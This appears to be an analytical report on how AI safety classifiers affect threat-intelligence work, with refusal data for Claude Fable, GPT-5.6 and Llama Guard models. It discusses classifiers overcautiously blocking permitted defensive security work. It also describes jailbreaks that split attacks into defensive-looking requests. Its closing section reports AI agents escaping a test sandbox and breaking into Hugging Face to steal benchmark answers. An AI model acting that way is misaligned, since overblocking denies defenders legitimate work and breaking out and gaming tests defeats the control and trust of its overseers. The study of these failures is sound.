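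With its default categories, Llama Guard 3 blocked most of the hacking documents, while Bossi and colleagues' own filter passed 91.5% of them. They describe Llama Guard's recall as very low, meaning that it let through a small share of the relevant documents. For a safety classifier, recall usually means the share of hazardous documents it flags, so the same result could count as high recall if the documents were hazardous.

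The researchers' own filter used two language models, with written instructions on what to exclude and what to look for. The altered Gemma 3 described each document's subject and technical details, and an ordinary Qwen3 model then decided whether the subject was relevant or prohibited. Given a suitable policy, a general-purpose model could therefore sort most of these documents as the researchers wished.

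### Why the category list matters

Llama Guard 3's default list has 14 categories, none of them for computer crime. The closest by name, code interpreter abuse, covers misuse of tools that run code for a model. Most other hacking falls under non-violent crimes, which Bossi and colleagues found also included drug trafficking and financial fraud. An advertisement for stolen passwords can therefore get the same label as one for cocaine. If the researchers had ignored that label to let the password advertisement through, they would also have let through the one for cocaine.

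Some commercial filters use the same grouping. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* says the company chose Llama Guard 3 for a product that screens prompts and shows customers the default categories. Cloudflare's documentation page *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories* lists fraud, theft, hacking and the illegal drug trade under non-violent crime. A customer who blocks that category to keep fraud out of a chatbot also blocks anything the classifier treats as help with hacking.

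Bossi and colleagues then redefined Llama Guard's fourteenth category as "Cyber Threat Intelligence" and listed its contents, including malware, exploit kits (ready-made packages of attack code), services for stealing passwords, and botnets. They also reversed the meaning of the verdict, so that a document passed only if Llama Guard returned "unsafe" with the new category's code. They wrote no rules for excluding other subjects because they expected Llama Guard to classify everything else as "safe".

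The change let through far more of the hacking documents, but also many more of the documents on prohibited subjects. Bossi and colleagues do not establish why, but Llama Guard was trained to find harmful text and may have used the new category as the nearest available label for documents that were harmful in some other way. Explicit exclusions might have helped. The researchers' own filter had them and Llama Guard's new category did not, so the comparison reflects differences in instructions as well as in the kind of model.

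Other results suggest that a classifier works best on the categories and examples it was trained for. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced the first version, which scored 0.945 out of 1 on its developers' own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, an outside test, when given a category list without examples. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes newer classifiers that learn to apply whatever policies the user supplies, judging each policy separately. Malware, hacking and cyberattacks were among the subjects that gained most from the final stage of training. Such a classifier might handle a threat intelligence category better than Llama Guard 3 did. Another option is to train a classifier from the start to recognise security text as a topic, without judging whether it is harmful.

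### How far forum posts stand in for vendor reports

*The Dark Side of the Web* (Schröer, Canevascini et al., 2025) distinguishes "first-hand" communications from criminals, such as forum posts and chats, from open sources such as social networks and from an organisation's internal data, such as logs. Analysts use the first-hand material too. *You Might Have Known It Earlier* (Paladini, Ferro et al., 2024) examined 88 million hacker-forum posts alongside 75,000 online articles to see whether forums could give early warning of threats. *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp et al., 2024) studied the use of language models to analyse such forums. A classifier that blocks forum posts therefore hinders defensive work, even if it passes every vendor report.

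The result is still a poor estimate of what would happen to vendor reports. Suppose a criminal posts, "Selling access to 300 office computers, message me for prices", and a security company later writes, "The group sold access to 300 office computers through a forum." Both sentences contain the same fact, but only the post helps anyone buy the access. At least in its current wording, Llama Guard's policy depends on this difference. NVIDIA, which hosts the successor model Llama Guard 4, lists the same kinds of categories and defines the one for violent crimes, for example, as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. By that standard, flagging the post is correct, but flagging the company's sentence would be a false positive.

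Many of Llama Guard's blocks in the dark-web test were probably correct in this sense. Bossi and colleagues measured whether documents were useful to an analyst, and a useful document can also be hazardous. They had no separate human judgement of which hacking documents were hazardous, so their test cannot give a false-positive rate. The documents were also not all forum posts. The collection has no separate label for forums, and they used it because they knew of no labelled set of dark-web forum conversations suited to the task.

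Vendor reports might still trigger some of the same flags, because they often quote criminals' posts and ransom notes, and some print attack commands. Llama Guard's input format also has places for a user's prompt and a model's answer, but none for an attached document. If an analyst pastes a report into the prompt, the classifier must rely on the wording alone to tell whether somebody else wrote the quoted passages.

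There is some evidence that the same classifier can pass benign security text. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a large test of safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 63.2% of the unsafe items and 0.0% of the safe ones in a set based on MITRE material. On a malware set, it flagged 73.7% of the unsafe items and 0.4% of the safe ones. These results make it unlikely that the model flags everything about hacking, but they do not show how it would treat a report of several thousand words that mixes attack details with advice.

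The smaller Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, did far worse on the MITRE set. It flagged 62.0% of the safe items and only 58.6% of the unsafe ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. A developer who chose it to save money could lose most of the benign security text and still miss much of the hazardous text.

Bossi and colleagues ran their technique extractor on the 105 vendor reports but give no Llama Guard results for them. Running Llama Guard on those reports, with human labels for any passages that contain usable attack code, would directly measure its false-positive rate on whole threat reports.

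## The same models on attack tasks and on investigations

Most threat reports start with an investigation, in which somebody searches logs to work out what the attackers did. A language model can do much of this searching as an agent, working in steps and choosing its own tools. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran the same models as agents on a set of attack challenges and on an investigation of two intrusions. They mainly studied what success costs on each kind of work, but they also counted refusals. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its attack runs and 5 of its 93 investigation runs.

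### The two tasks

The attack challenges came from Cybench, a collection of "capture the flag" problems from hacking competitions. In each one, the agent has to defeat some protection, for example by exploiting a website or breaking a cipher, to find hidden text called the flag. The agents could run shell commands and Python programs and submit up to three answers. Each model attempted 39 challenges three times, for 117 runs per model.

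For the investigation, the researchers used BOTS v1, the data from the first Boss of the SOC competition (a SOC is a security operations centre, where staff watch for intrusions). Splunk, which makes software for searching logs, published the data in 2017. It covers two incidents at the fictional Wayne Enterprises: a group called Po1s0n1vy defaced a website, and the Cerber ransomware infected a machine. The agents answered 31 questions worth 10,300 points. Each wrong answer revealed a hint, which reduced the points for a later correct answer. Three attempts at each question make 93 runs.

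The agents could search the Splunk logs, open individual events and run code. They could also look up files in the malware database VirusTotal, check who owned a domain and search the web, with limits on these outside services and a filter against published solutions. For 23 of the 31 questions, the prompt included findings from earlier questions, so the agent was continuing a case. Both tasks used the same agent program. Each main run had a spending limit of at least $2.10, except for one DeepSeek model's runs on Cybench.

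### How the researchers counted refusals

The program recorded a refusal when the provider ended a response with a code for filtered content, which points to a safety classifier. It also recorded one when the model wrote text without calling a tool and used a phrase from a list of apologies, statements of inability and references to policy. The first refusal normally stopped the run, and the program then scored whatever answer the agent had given so far.

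This works better than the phrase search in the student competition study because it does not count an agent as refusing when the agent calls a file "potentially malicious" and keeps searching. Like that search, though, it could count a harmless "I can't find that domain in the logs" as a refusal, and it would miss a deliberately vague answer.

The rules for counting refusals also differed between the tasks. A refusal on Cybench counted only if the run failed, while one on BOTS v1 counted wherever it appeared, even if the agent later answered correctly. The broader rule could only add refusals to the investigation column, so the true difference may be slightly larger than the table shows.

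| Model | Cybench runs refused | BOTS v1 runs refused | Cybench success | BOTS v1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 5 of 93 | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 2 of 93 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
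| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 86.4% | 73.0% |

For the strictest models, the Cybench scores mostly measure the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 of its 117 runs, and the other 106 ended in refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 77, had 39 refusals and failed once. Anthropic's content filter stopped every Fable 5 run before the agent used any tools. Claude Opus 4.8 shows no clear contrast between attack tasks and investigations, since the difference between 4.3% and 2.2% could easily be due to chance.

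A run can still succeed after a refusal. Fable 5 answered 89 of the 93 investigation runs correctly, so at least one of its five interrupted runs produced a correct answer. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover vulnerabilities, reports a similar result for attack tasks. Anthropic's filter interrupted 66 runs by two Claude agents, but 11 still succeeded because the agent had saved its exploit before the block or continued after it.

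### Vocabulary is a poor explanation

Fable 5 had no recorded refusal in 88 of the 93 investigation runs, even though it is hard to ask about a defaced website or a ransomware infection without using attack terms, and the agents then searched logs of the attackers' actions. If safeguards reacted only to security vocabulary, the model should have had far more trouble with these runs. On Cybench, the filter reacted when the conversation contained little more than the instructions and the challenge. The clearest difference between the investigation and Cybench was what the prompt asked the agent to do.

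The comparison does not show how the filter distinguished the two tasks. Kassianik and colleagues did not match the wording of the tasks, so the filter could have learned to recognise the standard format of a hacking competition without distinguishing attack from defence. A direct test would use the same log entries and technical terms in two requests, one to investigate an intrusion and one to repeat it.

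Claude's filters can also react to text with no security vocabulary. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system refused some prompts to Claude Fable 5.1 that contained lists of digits, under the category "cyber". The system refused 44% of the time when forty digits were written with spaces, and never when the same digits were written without them. The refusals did not recur when the researchers repeated part of the work in November. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test built on puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles presented formally but accepted some of those presented in prose.

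A text's form can therefore matter as well as its subject. This could affect threat reports, which often end with long lists of file hashes and IP addresses, but the digit experiment did not test such lists.

### How much 93 runs can establish

Five refusals in 93 runs is a rate of 5.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 12% if the runs were independent. The GPT-5.6 models had no refusals, but their true refusal rate could still be about one such run in thirty. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no refusals in 93 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^93, which falls to 5% when *p* is 3.2%.

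The runs were not independent, however, because each model attempted the same 31 questions three times. A question that triggers a filter once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where all three attempts always have the same outcome, a model with no refusals has passed only 31 separate tests, and its true refusal rate could be as high as 9%. Fable 5's five refusals must have come from at least two questions, and if they came from only two, the evidence would be closer to 2 refusals in 31, with an interval of roughly 1% to 21%. All 31 questions also come from just two incidents, so even these wider intervals don't account for how much refusal rates vary between intrusions.

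This doesn't change the main contrast, since even 21% is far below Fable 5's 100% on Cybench. It matters more to a security team that wants to know how often refusals will interrupt its work. The 5.4% is a rate per question investigated, and each question may take several requests to the model. Fable 5 averaged 1.7 refusals per run through all 31 questions, so a team using it on a long case should expect an occasional interruption.

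### Before and after account verification

Around 20 July 2026, the researchers' account passed the first tier of Trusted Verification, OpenAI's identity check. The researchers reran the three GPT-5.6 models on 23 July.

| Model | Cybench, before | Cybench, after | BOTS v1 points, before | BOTS v1 points, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
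| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Kassianik and colleagues give no refusal counts for the later runs, but the maximum can be worked out from the scores. Sol failed only 15 Cybench runs after verification, so its refusals under the same counting rule fell from 106 to at most 15. Terra's fell from 39 to at most 17. Models with more earlier refusals also improved more. Sol had the most refusals and gained 78 percentage points, Terra gained 20, and Luna, which had refused only 10 runs, lost 7. One would expect this pattern if verification had loosened a filter.

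The investigation scores weaken that explanation. All three fell by 12 to 14 points, and an identity check seems unlikely to make a model worse at searching logs. Something else probably changed between the two sets of runs, and it may have affected Cybench too. The researchers mention the different dates and possible changes in OpenAI's systems, and they do not credit verification alone. A better test would compare a verified and an unverified account on the same day.

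The result also applies only to attack tasks. The three models refused none of the investigation runs before verification, so verification had no false refusals to remove. Fable 5 wrongly refused some investigation runs, but the researchers have no verified runs for it.

### Old data and few live payloads

BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and some models seem to have learned the answers. When Kassianik and colleagues gave models only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 50.0%. When they also supplied the answers to earlier questions, Sol reached 77.2%. A model that has learned an answer needs fewer searches, which leaves fewer search results for a safety classifier to flag.

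This is less of a problem for Fable 5, which scored only 14.6% from the questions alone and must have found most of its answers in the logs. But it searched them very little, making 309 tool calls in 93 runs, or about three per run, compared with about 48 per run for DeepSeek v4 Flash at the same spending limit. Fable 5's filter therefore had relatively little attack data to check.

The prompts contained questions and short findings, but no malware or long lists of attack commands. Responders often have to give a model such material, as staff at the AI company Hugging Face did during an intrusion there. The 5.4% is best read as the rate for tidy questions about an old case, and it could be much higher for raw evidence from a new one.

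### Models of autumn 2026

Strict controls on attack work have since become normal. The consultancy Booz Allen reported in October 2026 that every US frontier provider it tested restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special access. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cisco published in December, covering attack, investigation and repair. Ten of its 28 models have no attack results, in eight cases because the provider refused such tasks or does not serve them. Those ten hold seven of the eight best scores on defence. Models with strict attack controls can evidently still investigate well, but the controls don't necessarily help, since the strongest models may also have the strictest controls.

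The defence part has 325 questions about 37 incidents. Agents study records from Windows networks, reconstruct what intruders did and analyse phishing campaigns, according to *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.6%. If refusals scored nothing, they account for at most the 23.4% of marks it missed, and probably much less, because the questions are hard. Even the best systems answered only 64.3% of those about hunting for threats in Windows records. A refusal rate like Fable 5's would fit easily within the missing 23.4%.

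Direct counts of refusals and filter blocks for Opus 5.5 vary widely with the task. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents on office work and pairs suspicious tasks with harmless versions. Providers' filters ended 10 of 13,500 runs across all models, including two by Opus 5.5. None of the ten was on a harmless version, and eight were on the same task, about leaking secrets. Opus 5.5 refused 41.4% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate text-based environments. Anthropic's system gave "violative cyber content" as the reason for nearly all of these refusals but did not identify the content that caused them. Opus 5.5 refused requests to explain software flaws in *CyberDualEval* about as often.

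Newer versions do not show a steady improvement either. In *GlobeBench*, Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%, but in *EnigmaForge*, blocks rose from 206 for Fable 5 to 585 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's models also vary by task. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 Cybench runs before verification, but none of 91 runs in *MobileCybench*.

For investigations, the most useful figures would come from recent attacks that models cannot have memorised. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks on internet-facing systems, launched an index in November 2026 that comes closer to this than BOTS v1. The index tests 46 models on 145 problems that involve writing detection rules or finding evidence of an attack, and checks their answers against recorded attack data. It also lists refusal rates alongside performance, time and cost, so a security team can see whether a model failed at a task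 or declined it.

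## Anthropic's cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and its successors

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. If a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

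According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic designed the cyber classifier to block not only exploit writing but also reconnaissance, discovery (exploring a network from the inside) and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to the next). Threat reports describe the same activities. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester tried 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards).

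### Complaints and the 5% figure

Security researchers complained within days, and Сизов (2026) reported several of their objections in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said that Fable 5 refused anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including requests to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch to Opus 4.8, and that the system seemed to react to keywords. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks.

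These accounts show that false positives occurred, but not how often. People who run into a block are more likely to post about it, and Fable 5 rarely refused in the investigation by Kassianik and colleagues. The complaints are compatible with Anthropic's 5% figure because it is an average over all sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with security. The figure also includes flags from the safeguards for biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

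The table shows how much security sessions would add to the overall rate if they made up a hypothetical 3% of all sessions.

| Share of security sessions flagged | Flagged security sessions per 1,000 sessions | Addition to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 50% | 15 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 100% | 30 | 3.0 percentage points |

In the middle row, an analyst would lose access to the stronger model in half of their sessions, but these flags would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate. Even if the classifiers flagged every security session, the overall rate could stay below 5%.

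If *s* is the share of sessions that are security work and *f* is the share of those that the classifiers flag, security work adds *s* × *f* to the overall rate. The published overall rate of below 5% therefore guarantees only that *f* is below 0.05/*s*. The classifiers could be flagging nearly half of security sessions if those made up 10% of all sessions, and every one of them if they made up less than 5%.

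The 5% includes correct flags on harmful requests, so it is not a false-positive rate either. A session also counts only once, no matter how many of its messages the classifiers flag.

### The June suspension and the new classifier

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

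It came back with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that this classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often.

Anthropic also said the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic believed the Amazon researchers had only reached the safety margin, which covers requests that are probably benign. The new classifier therefore made Fable 5 stricter about work that Anthropic considered unlikely to be dangerous.

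### Four categories and the safety margin

After the redeployment, Anthropic published detailed lists of what the classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, defence evasion, command and control (C2), exfiltration of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, privilege escalation, lateral movement, persistence | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
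| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, dark-web research, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, threat hunting, incident response, malware reverse engineering, news and high-level descriptions of attacks | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, or that could do very great harm. It concedes that defenders regularly carry out some of them, including defence evasion and exfiltration. It says that legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk dual use differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have, which a classifier can rarely establish from a conversation.

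The safety margin covers much of the low-risk group and some benign requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The low-risk group includes dark-web research, a standard part of threat intelligence. If Anthropic blocks this research on purpose, it may not count the block as a false positive, so its reported false positives could fall without analysts being able to do more of this work.

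The two categories that Anthropic intends to block match 11 of the 15 current tactics in ATT&CK, which analysts use to organise threat reports. Command and Control, Exfiltration, Impact (which includes ransomware and data destruction) and Resource Development (which includes setting up attack servers) match prohibited entries, as does Defense Evasion, which was a single tactic until its recent split. Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access and Lateral Movement correspond to high-risk dual use.

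None of the ATT&CK tactics, which are things attackers do, matches an entry on the benign list, which mostly contains defensive work such as studying past attacks. To treat threat reports correctly, a classifier has to distinguish carrying out an attack from studying one.

### How one report summary can fall on either side

The invented report on the logistics firm illustrates this difficulty. A one-paragraph summary for a manager would mention a false invoice, a malicious program and stolen contract files. Anthropic lists this kind of high-level attack description as benign.

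An analyst might instead ask for a summary of how the program survived reboots and contacted its server, with enough detail to search for it. This is threat hunting, which is also benign. But Anthropic's classifiers check the model's answers as well as users' requests, and this answer would describe a persistence method, which falls under high-risk dual use, and a C2 channel, which is prohibited. The more useful the summary is for detection, the more it resembles a design for the attacker's program, and Anthropic does not say how much detail a description can include and still count as high-level. With a large safety margin, the classifier might well block this summary.

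Later, the analyst might ask for a short script that makes the same hourly contact, to test whether the company's new alert works. The purpose is still defensive, but the script would be a working part of a C2 system. A block would be correct under Anthropic's rules even though it interrupts legitimate work.

The manager's summary should pass and the script should be blocked, but the analyst's summary is harder to predict. Its classification could depend on one quoted command or on how the analyst words the request. Raw evidence is probably even harder to classify because it lacks a report's explanatory text. Hugging Face staff ran into blocks when they gave attack logs to a model.

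A false positive on a summary usually does little harm, because Opus 4.8 can also summarise, and it scored higher than Fable 5 in the investigation by Kassianik and colleagues. A false positive does more harm when the stronger model would have done the task better, or when an interface blocks the request without falling back to another model.

### What Anthropic reported about Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

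Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, describes how the newer safeguards work. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation based partly on the probe's result.

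Almost any threat report should reach this second model, because threat reports are plainly about cybersecurity. If Fable 5 worked the same way, the design might also explain why it seemed like a keyword filter to Suiche, since a probe that reacts to a subject often reacts to its vocabulary.

Anthropic trained the second model on examples of prohibited exchanges, many of which its automated attackers had generated, and gave extra weight to long tasks by agents. An agent's overnight work reading dozens of threat reports and writing detection rules may resemble those examples more than an analyst's request for one summary does.

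Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did. It still blocks searches for them in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with because they lack the source. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model was better at cyber tasks, but said that users would see significantly fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in cyber false positives.

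A wider margin normally means more false positives. The new classifier could have had a wider margin and still produced fewer false positives if it was better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, because fewer benign requests would then fall inside the margin. Anthropic had also started allowing work that it used to block.

To measure the effect on defenders, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The system card lists secure coding, patching, incident response, containment and defensive configuration as work that triggers the classifier less often, but does not mention threat hunting or malware analysis. Errors may be most common in mixed sessions, such as one in which an analyst reads a report and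 then asks for the test script, but the test excluded these.

The same system card reports very low over-refusal by the model itself. On benign requests in 16 sensitive policy areas, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, compared with 0.01% and 0.59% for Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds in production, so they measure refusal training rather than what users experience. Combined with the complaints about blocks, the results suggest that the classifiers cause nearly all of the over-refusal, as *CyberDualEval* found for closed models in general.

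The classifiers also affect work outside security. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although the two models have identical weights. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards. According to paddo, the affected tasks involved no cyber work.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were cyber or biology blocks, cyber accounted for roughly three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55). Because the reported percentages are rounded, the true share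 could be anywhere from half to nearly all.

The two 60% reductions can't be combined into an 84% drop in false positives from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, because the earlier one refers to false positives and the later one to all blocks, including correct ones. Neither necessarily applies to threat intelligence, and in *EnigmaForge* blocks rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

Any measured rate also goes out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that used harmless academic questions, warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes the same point and adds that testing without the classifiers would measure a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot use.

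### Why Anthropic accepts false positives

Anthropic justifies the classifiers partly by what the model can do without safeguards. In June, it said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. One harmful answer could help someone break into many systems, and nobody can recall an exploit once it is out. After a false positive, a legitimate user usually gets an answer from Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time.

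The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Without it, any small weakness in the classifier would let harmful requests through, whereas with it, a small weakness lets through mostly benign or borderline requests and Anthropic has time to fix it. Anthropic says this happened with the Amazon bypass.

Outside tests support the concern that attackers will pose as defenders. According to Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours but never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as asking to fix a flaw or explain a type of vulnerability. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A classifier that allowed every request that looked defensive would make this approach easier.

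Waiting for a more precise classifier would also have delayed the model's broad release. Before the launch, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for such a model, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Penn of Anthropic said in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026) that erring on the side of caution was the only safe way to release the model broadly then.

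In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends this choice from the user's side. Thezvi argues that ordinary users were never going to get Mythos, so without these safeguards they would have had Opus all the time instead of in about 5% of cases. Thezvi still wants Anthropic to reduce that rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

That defence works best for the average user. Lee's experience suggests that a threat analyst may get the weaker model much more often than 5% of the time, and so benefit less from the arrangement. A further objection is that attackers can already read published posts such as Palmiotti's, so a model that summarises one saves them some reading but gives them little new information.

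Anthropic reasons similarly when it rates jailbreaks. One measure on its draft severity scale is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this standard, most summaries of published threat reports would also rate at or near zero, while a request to turn a report's description into working code would rate higher.

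The argument from unequal harms therefore justifies a large safety margin around exploit development, but gives much less support for blocking a summary of a public report. Anthropic could reply that its classifiers cannot yet reliably tell the two apart, and the later releases partly support this. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, with about 60% fewer cyber blocks. If so, most of the earlier blocks added little protection, but Anthropic needed months of work to remove them.

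### Verified access and its limits

If a classifier cannot identify the user, the developer can verify their identity separately. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards for approved security professionals. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded the program from one access tier to three, which its help page describes.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
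|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, checking of vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

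Defense Access suits most threat analysts. Applicants need a paid plan, proof of identity and a description of their security work, and organisations must also confirm they have certain security controls. Approved users get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with adjusted safeguards, so an analyst blocked on Fable would switch to Mythos. In return, most users must let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as closer monitoring in exchange for access without the filters.

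Verification provides the checkable authorisation that Campbell and colleagues wanted, and it lets Anthropic keep a wide safety margin for unknown users without applying it to known defenders. But it works poorly for some parts of the threat intelligence industry.

By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A company that uses Claude to investigate intrusions for clients needs separate approval for that service. Its staff must review the results, and clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt freely, such as a chatbot that answers questions about a vendor's threat reports. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and these organisations could include some threat intelligence companies.

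Anthropic warns that approved users may still see refusals and blocks on permitted work, but it does not say how often.

The programme also fits poorly with the list of benign uses, because incident response and malware analysis are on that list but are also among the uses of Defense Access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Verification has become a way for people whose work Anthropic calls benign to avoid the classifier's false positives.

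Some defenders can get the model's help without direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model themselves. Anthropic is therefore working with security companies on products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert. Such a product could turn threat reports into detection rules, but it would be less useful to an analyst who needs to ask follow-up questions.

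OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme, but before-and-after tests by Kassianik and colleagues give no evidence that it helps with investigations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that, through such programmes, AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities.

Organisations benefit most from verification if they apply before they need it. Two days is quick for planned work, but a team that is first blocked during an intrusion may not be able to wait that long.

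## Attack logs blocked during the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, were investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. When they gave the attack logs to hosted models, safeguards blocked much of the work. They did the analysis instead with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai.

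Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models write working exploits for known software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers it uses in its products. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package server, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

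### What the responders needed from a model

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions had failed. The responders had to find the ones that worked, list the stolen credentials so they could revoke them, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says AI agents did this work in hours, when it would usually take days.

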